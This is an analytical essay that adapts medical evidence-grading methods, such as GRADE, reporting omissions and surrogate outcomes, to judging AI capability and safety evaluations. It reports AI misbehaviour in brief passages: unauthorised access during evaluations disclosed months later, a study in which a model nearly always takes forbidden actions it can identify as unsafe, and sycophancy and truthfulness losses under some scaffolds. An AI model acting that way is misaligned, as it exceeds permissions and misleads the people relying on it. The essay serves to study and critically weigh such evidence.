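RECORD, a large trial designed to measure cardiovascular outcomes, was already under way. European regulators had asked for it in 2000, according to the review *Thiazolidinediones*. It assigned 4,447 people either to add rosiglitazone to their existing drug or to take two standard drugs together. Home, Pocock and colleagues (2009), in *Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy*, reported that over an average of five and a half years, 321 people on rosiglitazone and 323 in the other group went to hospital or died for cardiovascular reasons. Heart failure was about twice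 as common on rosiglitazone, with 61 cases against 29. For heart attacks, the estimate was a 14% increase, but the confidence interval ran from a 20% decrease to a 63% increase, and Home and colleagues called the data inconclusive. GlaxoSmithKline paid for the trial, and patients and doctors knew which drugs each patient was taking.

In September 2010 the FDA decided to restrict rosiglitazone to patients who were already doing well on it, or whose blood sugar other drugs couldn't control and who did not want its closest alternative (FDA, 2011). European regulators suspended it altogether. Researchers at Duke University then re-examined the original RECORD data, which had drawn criticism at an FDA meeting, and found no increased cardiovascular risk, according to Duke Health's *Re-Analysis of Diabetes Drug Finds No Higher Heart Attack Risk* (2013). The FDA lifted the prescribing restrictions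 that year, explaining that the new data did not confirm the 2007 signal (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2014). That is a weaker claim than saying the drug doesn't cause heart attacks, which RECORD's confidence interval was too wide to support. The FDA ended the rest of its rosiglitazone programme two years later (FDA, 2015).

The best evidence on what the original summaries had left out came later still, from *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (Wallach, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which used records of individual patients from 33 trials. Earlier meta-analyses had used the company's summaries of 29 of these trials. The patient records contained more heart attacks than the summaries in 26 of the 29, and fewer cardiovascular deaths in five. The new odds ratio was 1.17 for heart attacks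 (0.92 to 1.51) and 1.54 for heart failure (1.14 to 2.09), and adding trials without events barely changed the results. Some counts remained uncertain even with patient records. In a correction to the paper, Wallach, Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the number of fatal events in three trials differed from other reports by 28, 24 and 11. The company had blacked out all the causes of death in its report on a fourth trial.

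### Reclassifying events in antidepressant trials

Sometimes the evidence is already in the files but is recorded under inconsistent names. In 2003 the FDA noticed signs of more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among children taking the antidepressant paroxetine, and asked the makers of other antidepressants for their data. The trials had measured whether the drugs relieved depression. They recorded adverse events in case narratives, which are short accounts of what happened to a patient. One company might classify a deliberate overdose as a suicide attempt while another classified it as an accident.

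The FDA therefore worked with researchers at Columbia University on a standard way to classify the narratives. In *Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)*, Posner, Oquendo and colleagues describe how the companies searched 25 trials in children and adolescents and identified 427 events. Three experts from a panel of nine rated each event without knowing which patients had taken the drug, so their opinions of antidepressants could not influence how they classified doubtful cases. The FDA then audited whether other people could apply the method, with good results.

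Once the labels meant the same thing in every trial, the FDA could add up the events without anyone running a new trial. *Duty to Warn*, a commentary defending the warning that followed, gives an odds ratio of 1.71 for suicidal thoughts or behaviour on antidepressants compared with placebo, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.77, across 23 trials. In October 2004 the FDA ordered its most prominent kind of warning, and in 2006 extended it to young adults. The method could correct misleading labels, but it could not recover events that clinicians had not written down or companies had not passed on.

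Evaluators could do much the same with AI agents if they keep transcripts of the runs. To find out whether agents had human help, they would first define help (for example, by deciding whether restarting a crashed tool counts), then give the transcripts to raters who don't know which model produced them or whether the run succeeded. This would take far less time than repeating a set of 40-hour projects.

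### Four reasons for silence

A report may not mention an event because nobody looked for it, because people looked and it had not happened, because they found it and withheld it, or because it had happened but nobody had discovered it yet. The table applies these four explanations to a report that describes a long software project and doesn't mention human help.

| Reason for the silence | What happened | What a reviewer can check |
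|---|---|---|
| Not looked for | Nobody kept track of whether people stepped in | The stated scope and the list of things the evaluators logged |
| Looked for and absent | Evaluators checked every run and nobody had stepped in | How they checked, and how many runs |
| Found and withheld | Evaluators knew that people had stepped in and left it out | Redactions, or another account of the same test |
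| Not yet discovered | Somebody stepped in, but the evaluators had not noticed by the time they published | Stored logs, corrections and later versions of the report |

When a report does not mention that an agent had help, this is good evidence that the agent worked alone only if the evaluators checked for this, and evaluators who checked can easily say so in a sentence. Evaluators can also say that they did not check for something, as METR did for alignment in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, so the lack of alignment problems in that report is not reassuring.

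Most omissions come with no such explanation. Dhar and colleagues' one-page card for the model Qwen3-4B-Base lists "N.A." in every field for safety evaluations and outside risk assessments. The developer may have run no safety tests on this version, or may have run some and not published them, so a reviewer cannot take "N.A." to mean that tests found no safety problems.

The explanations can also overlap. If nobody searched the logs for human help, any instance in them was not looked for and has not yet been discovered. Whether the logs still exist matters in practice, because if they do, somebody can still search them.

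### How far silence should lower a probability

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much an omission is worth. Let *p* be the probability, before reading the report, that the event happened, and let *m* be the probability that the report would mention it if it had. Assume that the report would not mention an event that never happened. Then:

probability of the event, given silence = *p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)]

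Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 0.30 chance that somebody helped the agent during a test, and the report doesn't mention any help. If the evaluators would mention help only 20% of the time when it occurred, the chance that it occurred and went unmentioned is 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24. The total chance of no mention is 0.24 + 0.70 = 0.94, so the probability that somebody helped falls only to 0.24 / 0.94, or about 0.26. If they would mention help 90% of the time, perhaps because their protocol requires them to list every intervention, the probability falls to about 0.04.

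The conclusion therefore depends mostly on *m*, the probability that the report would mention help if there had been any, and *m* is easy to overestimate. For help to appear in the report, somebody must have looked for it, noticed it and decided to publish it. If those steps have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.5, *m* is their product, 0.2. For *m* to reach 0.9, each step would need a probability of about 0.97.

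Published AI evaluations give little reason to assume a high value of *m*. Reuel and colleagues checked the documentation of 635 benchmarks against a list of what it should include, and for the median benchmark only 10.7% was available. This shows that fields are usually empty, but it does not estimate *m*, because the fields describe how a test works and do not record incidents.

The absence of an event from several reports is stronger evidence than its absence from one only if each report could have mentioned it independently. Suppose the event has a 0.30 probability of having happened, and each of ten independent reports would have had a 20% chance of mentioning it if it had. If none does, the probability falls to about 0.04, as it would after one silent report with a 90% chance of mentioning it. Ten reports that all rely on the same unexamined logs provide no more evidence than one. Most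 published AI results come from a single party, so independent reports are often unavailable.

*m* also depends on whether the result would make the developer look good. A developer whose agent had reliably finished 40-hour projects would have a strong commercial reason to announce it, so if no announcement exists, that is some evidence that the agent can't do this. The same developer has much less reason to publicise how much help its agent needed. But tests this long are expensive, so a developer may have announced nothing because it never ran them.

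### When nothing happened in the runs that people examined

If evaluators looked for an event and never found it in *n* independent runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the rate at which it occurs. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* runs is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, which is very close to 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large.

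For 40-hour projects, the number of runs (*n*) will usually be small. If evaluators examined 20 runs and found no human help, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 15% on the rate of help, and the exact calculation gives 14%. The finding is therefore compatible with help in about one run in seven, which would matter to an employer who planned to run the agent unsupervised.

Only runs that somebody checked for the event count towards *n*. If an institute ran an agent 1,000 times but searched only 100 transcripts and found no cases, the bound is 3%, not 0.3%. If the search would catch only half of the cases, the bound roughly doubles, to 6%. The runs also have to resemble those in the target question. A thousand ten-minute tasks provide little evidence about whether an agent needs help on the fourth day of a task.

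The rule can also give too low a bound if the reviewer selects runs because nothing happened in them. Among the 54 trials that Friedrich and colleagues analysed, 16 had no heart attacks, and those 16 included 4,241 patients. Applying the rule to them alone would give an upper bound of 0.07%, yet about 0.7% of patients across the trials had heart attacks, ten times that bound. The same error arises when a developer publishes only the runs in which nothing happened.

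### Incidents disclosed months later

In 2026 Anthropic and Google both confirmed unauthorised access during AI evaluations months after it had happened. A report published in the meantime could have omitted such an incident either because its writers didn't know about it or because they knew and chose to wait. The public announcement alone doesn't show which. To find out, a reviewer needs the date on which somebody first noticed the access, as well as the dates of the event, the report and the announcement.

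The extraction form should include all four dates. If the discovery came after the report, the omission was a failure to detect, and the reviewer should lower *m* for other reports that relied on the same monitoring. If the discovery came first, the developer chose not to publish it, and the reviewer should trust the developer's other reports less, even on subjects that its monitoring covers well. In both cases, the reviewer should give a recent report less weight than an older, uncorrected one, because people have had less time to find what it missed.

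### Scores that developers choose to publish

Developers also choose which benchmark scores to publish. Nissen and Wolski could include 26 unpublished trials because the company's registry listed them. A reviewer of AI evaluations seldom has a list of the tests a developer ran, and Reuel and colleagues note that developers report inconsistent sets of evaluations, which makes it hard to define what is missing. Earlier system cards can partly replace a registry. If a developer reported the same coding benchmark for its last three models but not for the fourth, the omission means more than if the developer had never used that benchmark. Before assuming that the result was bad, the reviewer should look for an innocent reason. The test may have a flaw, for example, or scores may be so high that it no longer distinguishes between models.

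A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that this happened on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some developers could test versions privately and choose which results to make public, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The leaderboard's operators replied that every developer was free to submit more models, and that it made little sense to publish scores for versions the public couldn't use.

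That reply is more about fairness between developers than about the effect of selection. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions. Their scores will still differ by chance, and the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value, or about 2 with 27 versions. If the versions do differ in quality, picking the top scorer also tends to find a better model, so part of its lead is real. A fresh test of the released version removes the part due to luck. Where such a test exists, the reviewer should use its score and record beside it the number of versions tested.

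## Rating how far a result lies from the question

Once the records are in a common form, a reviewer can see how each result differs from the target question and must then judge how much the differences matter. Medical reviewers often do this with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system used by more than 100 health organisations, according to the GRADE Working Group. Reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops for each serious weakness. Indirectness is one such weakness. The others are risk of bias, imprecision, unexplained disagreement between studies, and signs that studies with unwelcome results were not published.

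### Lowering certainty by one or two levels

In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt and colleagues ask the reviewer to list every substantial difference between the studies and the target question in population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For each difference, the reviewer judges how likely it is that the effect would be substantially larger or smaller in the target situation. If that is likely, the reviewer lowers the certainty rating by one level, or by two if the mismatch is severe. Guyatt, Eachempati and colleagues (2026) have since turned this judgement into an algorithm in *A decision algorithm for assessing indirectness in core GRADE*.

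Most differences between a result and the question don't lower the rating. *Considerations of complexity in rating certainty of evidence in systematic reviews*, a guide for global health researchers, repeats GRADE's original advice that an exact match is rare and usually unnecessary. Reviewers should worry more if many patients didn't take the treatment, if the comparison treatment was poor, or if the researchers measured a surrogate outcome. They should also expect to lower the rating when they sought indirect evidence because direct evidence was missing or weak.

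How much a mismatch matters depends partly on which way it pushes the result. In some trials comparing the kidney cancer drugs interferon-alfa and sunitinib, patients who got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib or a similar drug. This is a mismatch for a reviewer who wants to compare the drugs without switching. But sunitinib and related drugs still did better, with a relative survival of 1.3 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.5), and switching could only have reduced their advantage. Guyatt and colleagues therefore see no need to lower certainty that sunitinib is better. If the two groups had done equally well, it would have been unclear whether interferon-alfa worked or the later sunitinib had helped the patients who switched.

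A reviewer also has to judge how serious several mismatches are together. *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* suggests that a surrogate outcome or a different population is likely to be a serious problem alone, and that the two together are likely to be very serious. In GRADE, a serious problem normally lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two. But reviewers are not supposed to add up levels mechanically. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, advises them to check at the end that the rating matches their considered view of the evidence.

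That advice prevents some absurd results, but it also lets reviewers adjust a rating to suit what they already believe. The risk is particularly high with AI because many people have strong opinions about what the systems can do. Reviewers can reduce this risk by listing the mismatches and rating each one before they look at the scores.

### Differences that can be tested and differences that can't

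Indirectness is easy to confuse with inconsistency, which is unexplained variation between the results of different studies. Suppose a reviewer wants to know how well a drug works in old people. If some trials enrolled old people and others young people, the reviewer can compare their results. If the results differ and age doesn't explain the difference, the problem is inconsistency. If every trial enrolled young people, the evidence is indirect, and the reviewer has to argue from biology or similar diseases that age does or doesn't matter. Guyatt and colleagues call this kind of reasoning less secure.

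*Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers preparing for a test to name a few features that might change the effect, ideally no more than three, before they see the results. They should also say in which direction each feature would change it. A reviewer who thinks that age might matter but can't say whether the drug would work better in older or younger patients should drop the idea, because with enough vague hypotheses, one will fit by chance.

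One of their examples shows how unreliable a good argument can be. A review team wanted to know whether people with HIV and tuberculosis should start HIV drugs immediately or wait. Patients with very few CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, had more adverse immune reactions, so it was reasonable to expect early treatment to be worse for them. The trials included patients with high and low counts, so the team could check. Any benefit from early treatment seemed to be in the patients with low counts, although the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.12). If the trials had enrolled only patients with high counts, the team would have had to rely on the argument about immune reactions.

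A reviewer can test some of the mismatches in the 40-hour question in the same way. METR has results for tidy and messy tasks, and found that agents did worse on the messy ones. It also has results both for work that a program scored and for work that people judged as a whole. But its tasks are self-contained, so a reviewer can't use them to test how much harder a project becomes inside a large existing code base.

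The reviewer could look for another report with tasks in existing code and compare it with METR's. The two reports would probably also differ in the model, scaffold and scoring, any of which could explain a difference in results. *Core GRADE 3* gives more credence to comparisons within a study for the same reason that Park and colleagues compared scores only within a table. If one evaluator gave the same agent both kinds of task, the results could be better evidence than ten unrelated reports.

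### Warfarin and hydroxychloroquine

The review of heart valves in dialysis patients is a good example of indirect evidence that deserves some confidence. Unlike a mechanical valve, a valve made from biological tissue doesn't require long-term anticoagulant drugs. The direct evidence was weak, so the reviewers used five trials of the anticoagulant warfarin, in which the rate of bleeding was 2.99 times as high as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13).

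Their final rating was moderate, two levels above the rating for the direct evidence. The argument has two steps. Medical practice guarantees that patients with a mechanical valve take an anticoagulant, and the trials measured the bleeding that anticoagulants cause in people. The remaining doubt is whether dialysis patients respond differently.

The conclusion is also modest. The reviewers were moderately certain that mechanical valves increase bleeding, which would still be true if the rate for dialysis patients were double instead of triple. They would be wrong only if kidney failure cancelled out the effect of warfarin. It also helps that bleeding is a harm, because Guyatt and colleagues expect a drug's side effects to be similar whatever illness it treats, but think it unwise to assume the same about its benefits.

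Part of the case that hydroxychloroquine would benefit covid-19 patients came from experiments on cells in a dish. *COVID-19 Therapeutic Options Under Investigation* describes an experiment in which a low concentration of the drug, 0.72 micromoles per litre, produced half its maximum effect against the virus. In another experiment, researchers used concentrations that approved doses can produce in a patient's blood and found no significant reduction in the amount of virus. So there was reason to doubt the dose even before considering whether less virus in a dish would mean fewer deaths.

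RECOVERY, a large British trial, tested hydroxychloroquine directly in hospital patients. *Current COVID-19 treatments*, a review of the early research, reports that 421 of 1,561 patients on the drug died within 28 days (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 who received usual care (25.0%). The risk ratio was 1.09, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.23, so a large benefit was very unlikely. Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days (59.6% against 62.9%). *Efficacy of Ivermectin, Chloroquine/Hydroxychloroquine, and Azithromycin in Managing COVID-19* reviewed 11 late-stage trials of hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine, and most found no significant benefit.

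RECOVERY is still indirect evidence about people who are ill at home. The PRINCIPLE trial was supposed to fill that gap, but regulators closed its hydroxychloroquine arm early. *The PRINCIPLE randomised controlled open label platform trial of hydroxychloroquine* reports no evidence of fewer hospital admissions or deaths, though the trial was too small to be conclusive. Only about half of the participants had a covid test, and only 10.4% of those people tested positive, so many participants may not have had the disease, even though the trial seemed to match the question. People on the drug first felt better about two days sooner, but the effect was greater among those without a test result than among those with a positive test.

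For AI, the closest equivalent to the warfarin argument would start from a fact about the system that holds for every task. For example, a model that can process only a limited amount of text at once has the same limit in a benchmark and in an employer's project. A high score on programming questions is more like the result in a dish. It measures something that good engineers also have, but finishing a project requires much more.

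### Why surrogate outcomes lose the most

Guyatt and colleagues roughly estimate how likely a mismatch in each element of the question is to require a lower rating. The likelihood is low for the population, intermediate for the intervention, substantial for the comparison if an effective treatment already exists, and high for the outcome. It is high for the outcome because treatments that improve a surrogate outcome have often proved disappointing when researchers measured the outcomes patients care about. For example, rosiglitazone's effect on blood sugar did not show how it affected the heart.

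How much to lower the rating depends on how closely the surrogate tracks the real outcome. People with kidney failure have abnormal calcium and phosphate levels, which can lead to broken bones and heart attacks. Early trials of new treatments measured only calcium and phosphate, so *Core GRADE 5* lowers the rating by two levels. Bone density predicts fractures better, so the rating may drop by only one level when trials measure that instead.

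A result can also be indirect because it was measured too early. MAGICapp's *How to rate indirectness*, which reproduces GRADE's older guidance, describes a three-week relaxation programme for people with learning disabilities who behaved aggressively. The programme reduced disruptive behaviour at three months, but the reviewers wanted to know its effect at nine months or later, and the effects of some similar programmes had faded by six months. The guidance allows rating the evidence down by one level or two in this case. Similarly, an agent that does well in the first four hours of a project may not do well in the following 36.

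Some evidence suggests that surrogates give too favourable a picture on average. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* found larger effects in the trials that US regulators had relied on, which used surrogates, than in later trials with outcomes that mattered to patients. The comparison is weak because there were only three such later trials, and trials of this kind seldom tested exactly the same treatment against the same alternative. The paper also cites an earlier study of 324 cardiovascular trials, in which those with surrogate outcomes were more likely to report a positive result.

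Researchers often don't defend their choice of surrogate. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites an analysis of 626 trials, 17% of which used a surrogate as the main outcome. Researchers discussed whether the surrogate was valid in only a third of those.

### Benchmark scores as surrogates

Almost every benchmark score is a surrogate, since hardly anyone wants a model to pass a benchmark for its own sake. Asking about a benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability it is supposed to measure, is like asking whether bone density predicts fractures. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, found 2,189 with suitable keywords in the title or abstract, and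 used a language model to reduce these to 522. A team of 29 experts then chose the final 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-English request. About 41% used at least some artificial tasks, and 81% scored at least some answers by exact match. Only 31% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison that would best help a reviewer decide between one level and two.

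The choice of questions can also limit what a score means. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers, where language models struggle. Software benchmarks could have a similar problem. If the designers include only projects that a program can score, they will tend to leave out the ones where it's hard to say what the customer wants.

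A score can also be too low for irrelevant reasons. About 21% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format, and a model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may receive no credit. So although many benchmark scores overstate how well a model would do at real work, a reviewer shouldn't assume that all of them do.

About 53% of the papers presented some evidence for construct validity. That figure is probably generous, because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Two reviewers assessed a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.524, where 1 is perfect. The review covers papers only up to 2024, so it includes few of the long agent tasks that matter for the 40-hour question.

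A reviewer therefore can't use the percentages to decide how far to lower a particular benchmark's rating, but can ask the questions behind them: whether the designers defined the ability, how they chose the tasks, and whether they compared the scores with anything closer to real use. The reviewer can also check whether the scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability and differ from those for unrelated abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach for 56 benchmarks.

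### Using the scheme for AI

The four elements also apply to AI, but the medical likelihoods don't. In the table below, the medical ratings come from *Core GRADE 5*, and the AI ratings are a proposal based on the evidence so far.

| Element | Chance that a mismatch matters in medicine | Common mismatch in AI | Chance that it matters in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, or task and setting | Low | Short, self-contained tasks in place of a long project in existing code | High |
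| Intervention, or system and setup | Intermediate | An older model, another scaffold or a smaller budget | High, though often in a known direction |
| Comparison | Substantial if an effective treatment exists | A newcomer's working time in place of an insider's | Substantial |
| Outcome | High | Automatic tests in place of acceptance by the person who wanted the work | High |

The biggest change is in the first row. Medical reviewers can often ignore differences between patients because relative effects seldom vary much. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical treatment that reduces the risk of an event by a third. It cuts the risk from 30% to 20% in a high-risk group and from 3% to 2% in a low-risk group. The absolute benefit is ten times larger in the high-risk group, but the relative effect is the same. A reviewer can therefore take the relative effect from a trial in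 one group and apply it to the starting risk in another.

This doesn't work for the 40-hour question, which is about how often an agent succeeds. A success rate is an absolute quantity, more like the 30% and the 3% than the reduction by a third, and even in medicine absolute quantities vary from group to group. Within one company, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time on one kind of work and 25% of the time on another, so a rate from one kind of task can't simply be applied to another.

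Relative results are not reliably stable either. One model can lead another overall but trail it on software engineering, as is the case with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index. Uplift studies measure a relative effect, such as how much faster programmers work with AI help, but nobody has shown that such an effect stays the same from one model to the next. A reviewer who applies last year's estimate to this year's model therefore needs a separate argument that it still holds.

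Growth rates may be a partial exception. METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons across several domains, even though the horizons differed. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the pattern holds more widely, results in one domain could be decent evidence of how fast agents are improving in another, but poor evidence of how good they already are. However, METR's domains were all measurable, and those that can't be measured may behave differently.

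The second row of the table is difficult because AI systems change quickly. Medicine has the same problem with devices such as continuous glucose monitors, whose sensors once lasted a few days and now last for weeks or months. Guideline writers either exclude studies of obsolete monitors or include them and lower the rating. With AI, reviewers can often do better by considering whether the old model succeeded or failed. Newer models are usually more capable, so if an old model could do a task, a new one probably can too, and there is little reason to lower the rating. A failure by the old model is only weak evidence about the new one.

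This reasoning doesn't work for safety, where an old success may no longer hold. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibody treatments reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies were much worse at neutralising them. A guideline panel strongly recommended against using the treatments, without waiting for new trials. A test of a model's safeguards against last year's attacks could go out of date just as fast.

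On the comparison, METR's use of newcomers makes an agent's horizon look longer than it would against the insider in the target question. Guyatt and colleagues describe reviewers who wanted to compare burosumab, a drug for a rare bone disease, with conventional treatment but found only a trial against placebo. The reviewers used that trial to estimate the largest advantage the drug could have over conventional treatment, and lowered the rating by one level. METR's horizon can likewise serve as a rough upper limit on the horizon against an insider, at least for tasks like METR's.

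### Four reports on the 40-hour question

Four reports from 2026 show how the ratings work: METR's May estimate for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Jarred Sumner's July account of porting Bun, OpenAI's September figures on how often people had to help its agents, and a July study of research agents.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* (2026). The horizon could therefore be above or below 40 hours, but GRADE rates that imprecision separately. The result is indirect because the tasks are self-contained and well specified, the human times come from people new to the task, and a program does the scoring. All three mismatches tend to make the agent look better than it would on the target question. The model's age has the opposite effect, since stronger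 models have come out since May. METR's November update should now replace this estimate, but a reviewer would have to rate the update on the same four elements.

Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript. Porting means rewriting software for another language or system. The port was real work on an existing code base, so it is closer to the target question than most benchmark tasks. But a port is easier to specify than most projects, because the old program already shows what the new one should do. The target question also allows no help after the start, so the setup doesn't match if Sumner guided the agents along the way. A single port can't establish that agents succeed in at least half of attempts, and people are more likely to write about their successes than their failures.

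OpenAI's figures cover real work at the company, including tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the tasks of that length that the agents completed, so fewer than half of all attempts succeeded without help, whatever the overall success rate was. The tasks are much shorter than 40 hours, but this mismatch works like the switching in the sunitinib trials. If agents usually can't finish a day's work alone, they are unlikely to finish a week's, so the difference in length doesn't weaken a negative answer. However, work at an AI company may be unusual.

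In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Expert judgment of the finished work is close to what the target question requires, but the task is not close, because an agent can write working software and still choose a bad experiment or draw the wrong conclusion from it. Two cases with older models are also weak evidence of how often current agents would succeed.

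The table shows how many levels each mismatch lowers certainty. The total is a judgement with a maximum of two levels, so it isn't always the sum of the row.

| Report | System and setup | Task and setting | Comparison | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Claude Mythos Preview | 0: older model, so if anything too low | 1: self-contained tasks | 1: people new to the task | 1: automatic scoring | 2 |
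| Sumner, porting Bun | 1 if he guided the agents | 1: a port, with the old program as a guide | 1: no engineer doing the same port for comparison | 1: one project, so no success rate | 2 |
| OpenAI, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 0: recent agents on real work | 1: one AI company's work | 0: estimated human times, but far below 40 hours | 0: records human help | 1 |
| Kirgis and colleagues, research agents | 1: failures of older models | 2: open-ended research | 1: no 40-hour human time | 0: experts judged the result | 2 |

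On these ratings, OpenAI's figures are the closest to the target question, and they suggest the answer is no. Their closeness isn't enough to make that answer moderately certain. Under GRADE, evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, but there is no agreed starting level for a company's account of its own agents, which readers can't check. OpenAI at least had little reason to exaggerate how much help its agents needed.

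The rating also depends on what OpenAI counted as an intervention. If approving a routine file-access request counted, some of the agents may have been capable of finishing alone, and the outcome column should be 1 instead of 0. If only correcting the agent's work counted, the 0 is fair. A reviewer would need that definition before relying on the figure.

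## Features of an evaluation that change its result

A difference between a report and the target question matters only if it involves a moderator, a feature that affects the size of the result. In 2026, evaluators measured the effects of several moderators by changing one feature and keeping everything else the same, and some of the effects were very large. Differences in moderators are also one reason two organisations can publish different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

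### Scaffold

Changing the scaffold produced one of the largest effects on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both results on the same day. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The run with the Provider Adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard harness.

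The two runs used different levels of reasoning effort, so the 37-point gap isn't due to the scaffold alone. With effort held equal, the gap was 36 points at maximum effort and 80 points at low effort.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers an explanation from an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own later runs of Astra supported its finding.

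Both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter tests a model with the features its developer built for it. The 40-hour question specifies a current coding scaffold, so the Provider Adapter result is closer to it. Comparing a score of one kind with a score of the other is a mistake. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage did this, comparing Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's Standard harness score, 62.7%.

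Scaffolds can also change how safe a model appears. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold gave the model simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its first draft. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into sub-questions, sends each to a separate call to the model, and combines the answers in a final call. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

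Some effects on individual tests and models are much larger than the averages. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, map-reduce lowered the share of truthful answers from 83.5% to 64.2%. For DeepSeek V3.2, the drop was 37.8 points. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with map-reduce and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better, so the average over five models barely changed. A reviewer therefore can't correct for this scaffold by adding a fixed number of points.

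Much of the harm seems to have occurred because the calls that answered the sub-questions almost never received the answer options, even though three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, but Llama 4 recovered nothing. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, has its own version of map-reduce, in which every call receives the original question. On 50 questions about social bias, DeepSeek's score fell 4 points with that version and 28 with Gringras's. "Map-reduce" alone is therefore too vague an entry for the setup field of an extraction form.

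### Response format

Gringras also gave five models the same 220 questions with and without answer options. Without options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, but scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 9.2 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the others, so some of each difference may come from the scoring. The format also changed which model was least sycophantic, from GPT-5.2 with options (57.1% non-sycophantic answers, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6) to Opus 4.6 without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

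Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, studied a bigger change, from asking a model whether an action is safe to letting it act. They wrote 300 pairs of situations. The situations in each pair have the same task and proposed action but differ in one fact, such as whether company policy permits an upload. Six models responded in three formats. In the judgement format, the models said whether to allow or block the action. In the admission format, they could take the proposed action or stop. In the open format, they could take it, stop or do something else.

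Chen and colleagues measured how much the one fact changed the response, which they call sensitivity. In the judgement format, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of unsafe actions and 0.6% of safe ones, a sensitivity of 58.8 points. In the open format, it took the proposed action 100% of the time when it was safe and 98.3% of the time when it was unsafe, a sensitivity of 1.7 points. The model could often recognise a forbidden action in the judgement format, but it nearly always took such actions in the open format.

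The facts came in four kinds, giving 24 combinations of model and kind of fact. Chen and colleagues ranked these combinations by sensitivity in each format. The rank correlation was 0.817 between judgement and admission, and 0.470 between judgement and open action. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

A correlation of 0.47 means that combinations with a high sensitivity in judgement tend to have a higher one in action too, but it is too weak to predict an individual case. The judgement ranking accounts for only about 22% (0.47 squared) of the variation in the action ranking. A reviewer who used the judgement scores to guess which of two combinations had the higher sensitivity in action would be wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

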